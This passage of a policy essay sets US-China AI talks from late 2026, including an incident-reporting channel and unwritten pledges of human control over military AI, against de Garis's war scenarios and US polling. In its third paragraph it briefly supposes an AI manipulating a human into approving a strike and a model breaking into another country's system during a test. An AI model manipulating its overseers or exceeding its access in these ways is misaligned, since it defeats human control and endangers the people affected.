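But the United States and China are also talking about AI, and such talks play almost no part in de Garis's scenarios. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) quotes the Chinese account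 as saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, neither country can accuse the other of breaking the agreement, and neither has much reason to rely on it.

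Even a written version would deal with only part of the problem, because a rule that a human must approve every strike limits how armies use their machines but not how intelligent the machines become. The Terrans fear a machine intelligent enough to talk the human into approving. The incident channel may be more useful. If a Chinese model broke into an American system during a test, a quick explanation could stop the United States from mistaking the accident for an attack. Fearon's theory of war offers some support for this, since leaders who know more about each other have fewer chances to miscalculate.

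Rivalry has therefore prevented a limit on AI, though governments have still been able to negotiate. It also seems to matter more to governments than to voters. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half of Americans said that competing with China should be a very important aim of AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of human control. De Garis expected frightened voters to force reluctant governments to ban the machines. American voters might be willing to compete less with China in return for more human control of AI, but no one has yet asked them to vote on that choice.
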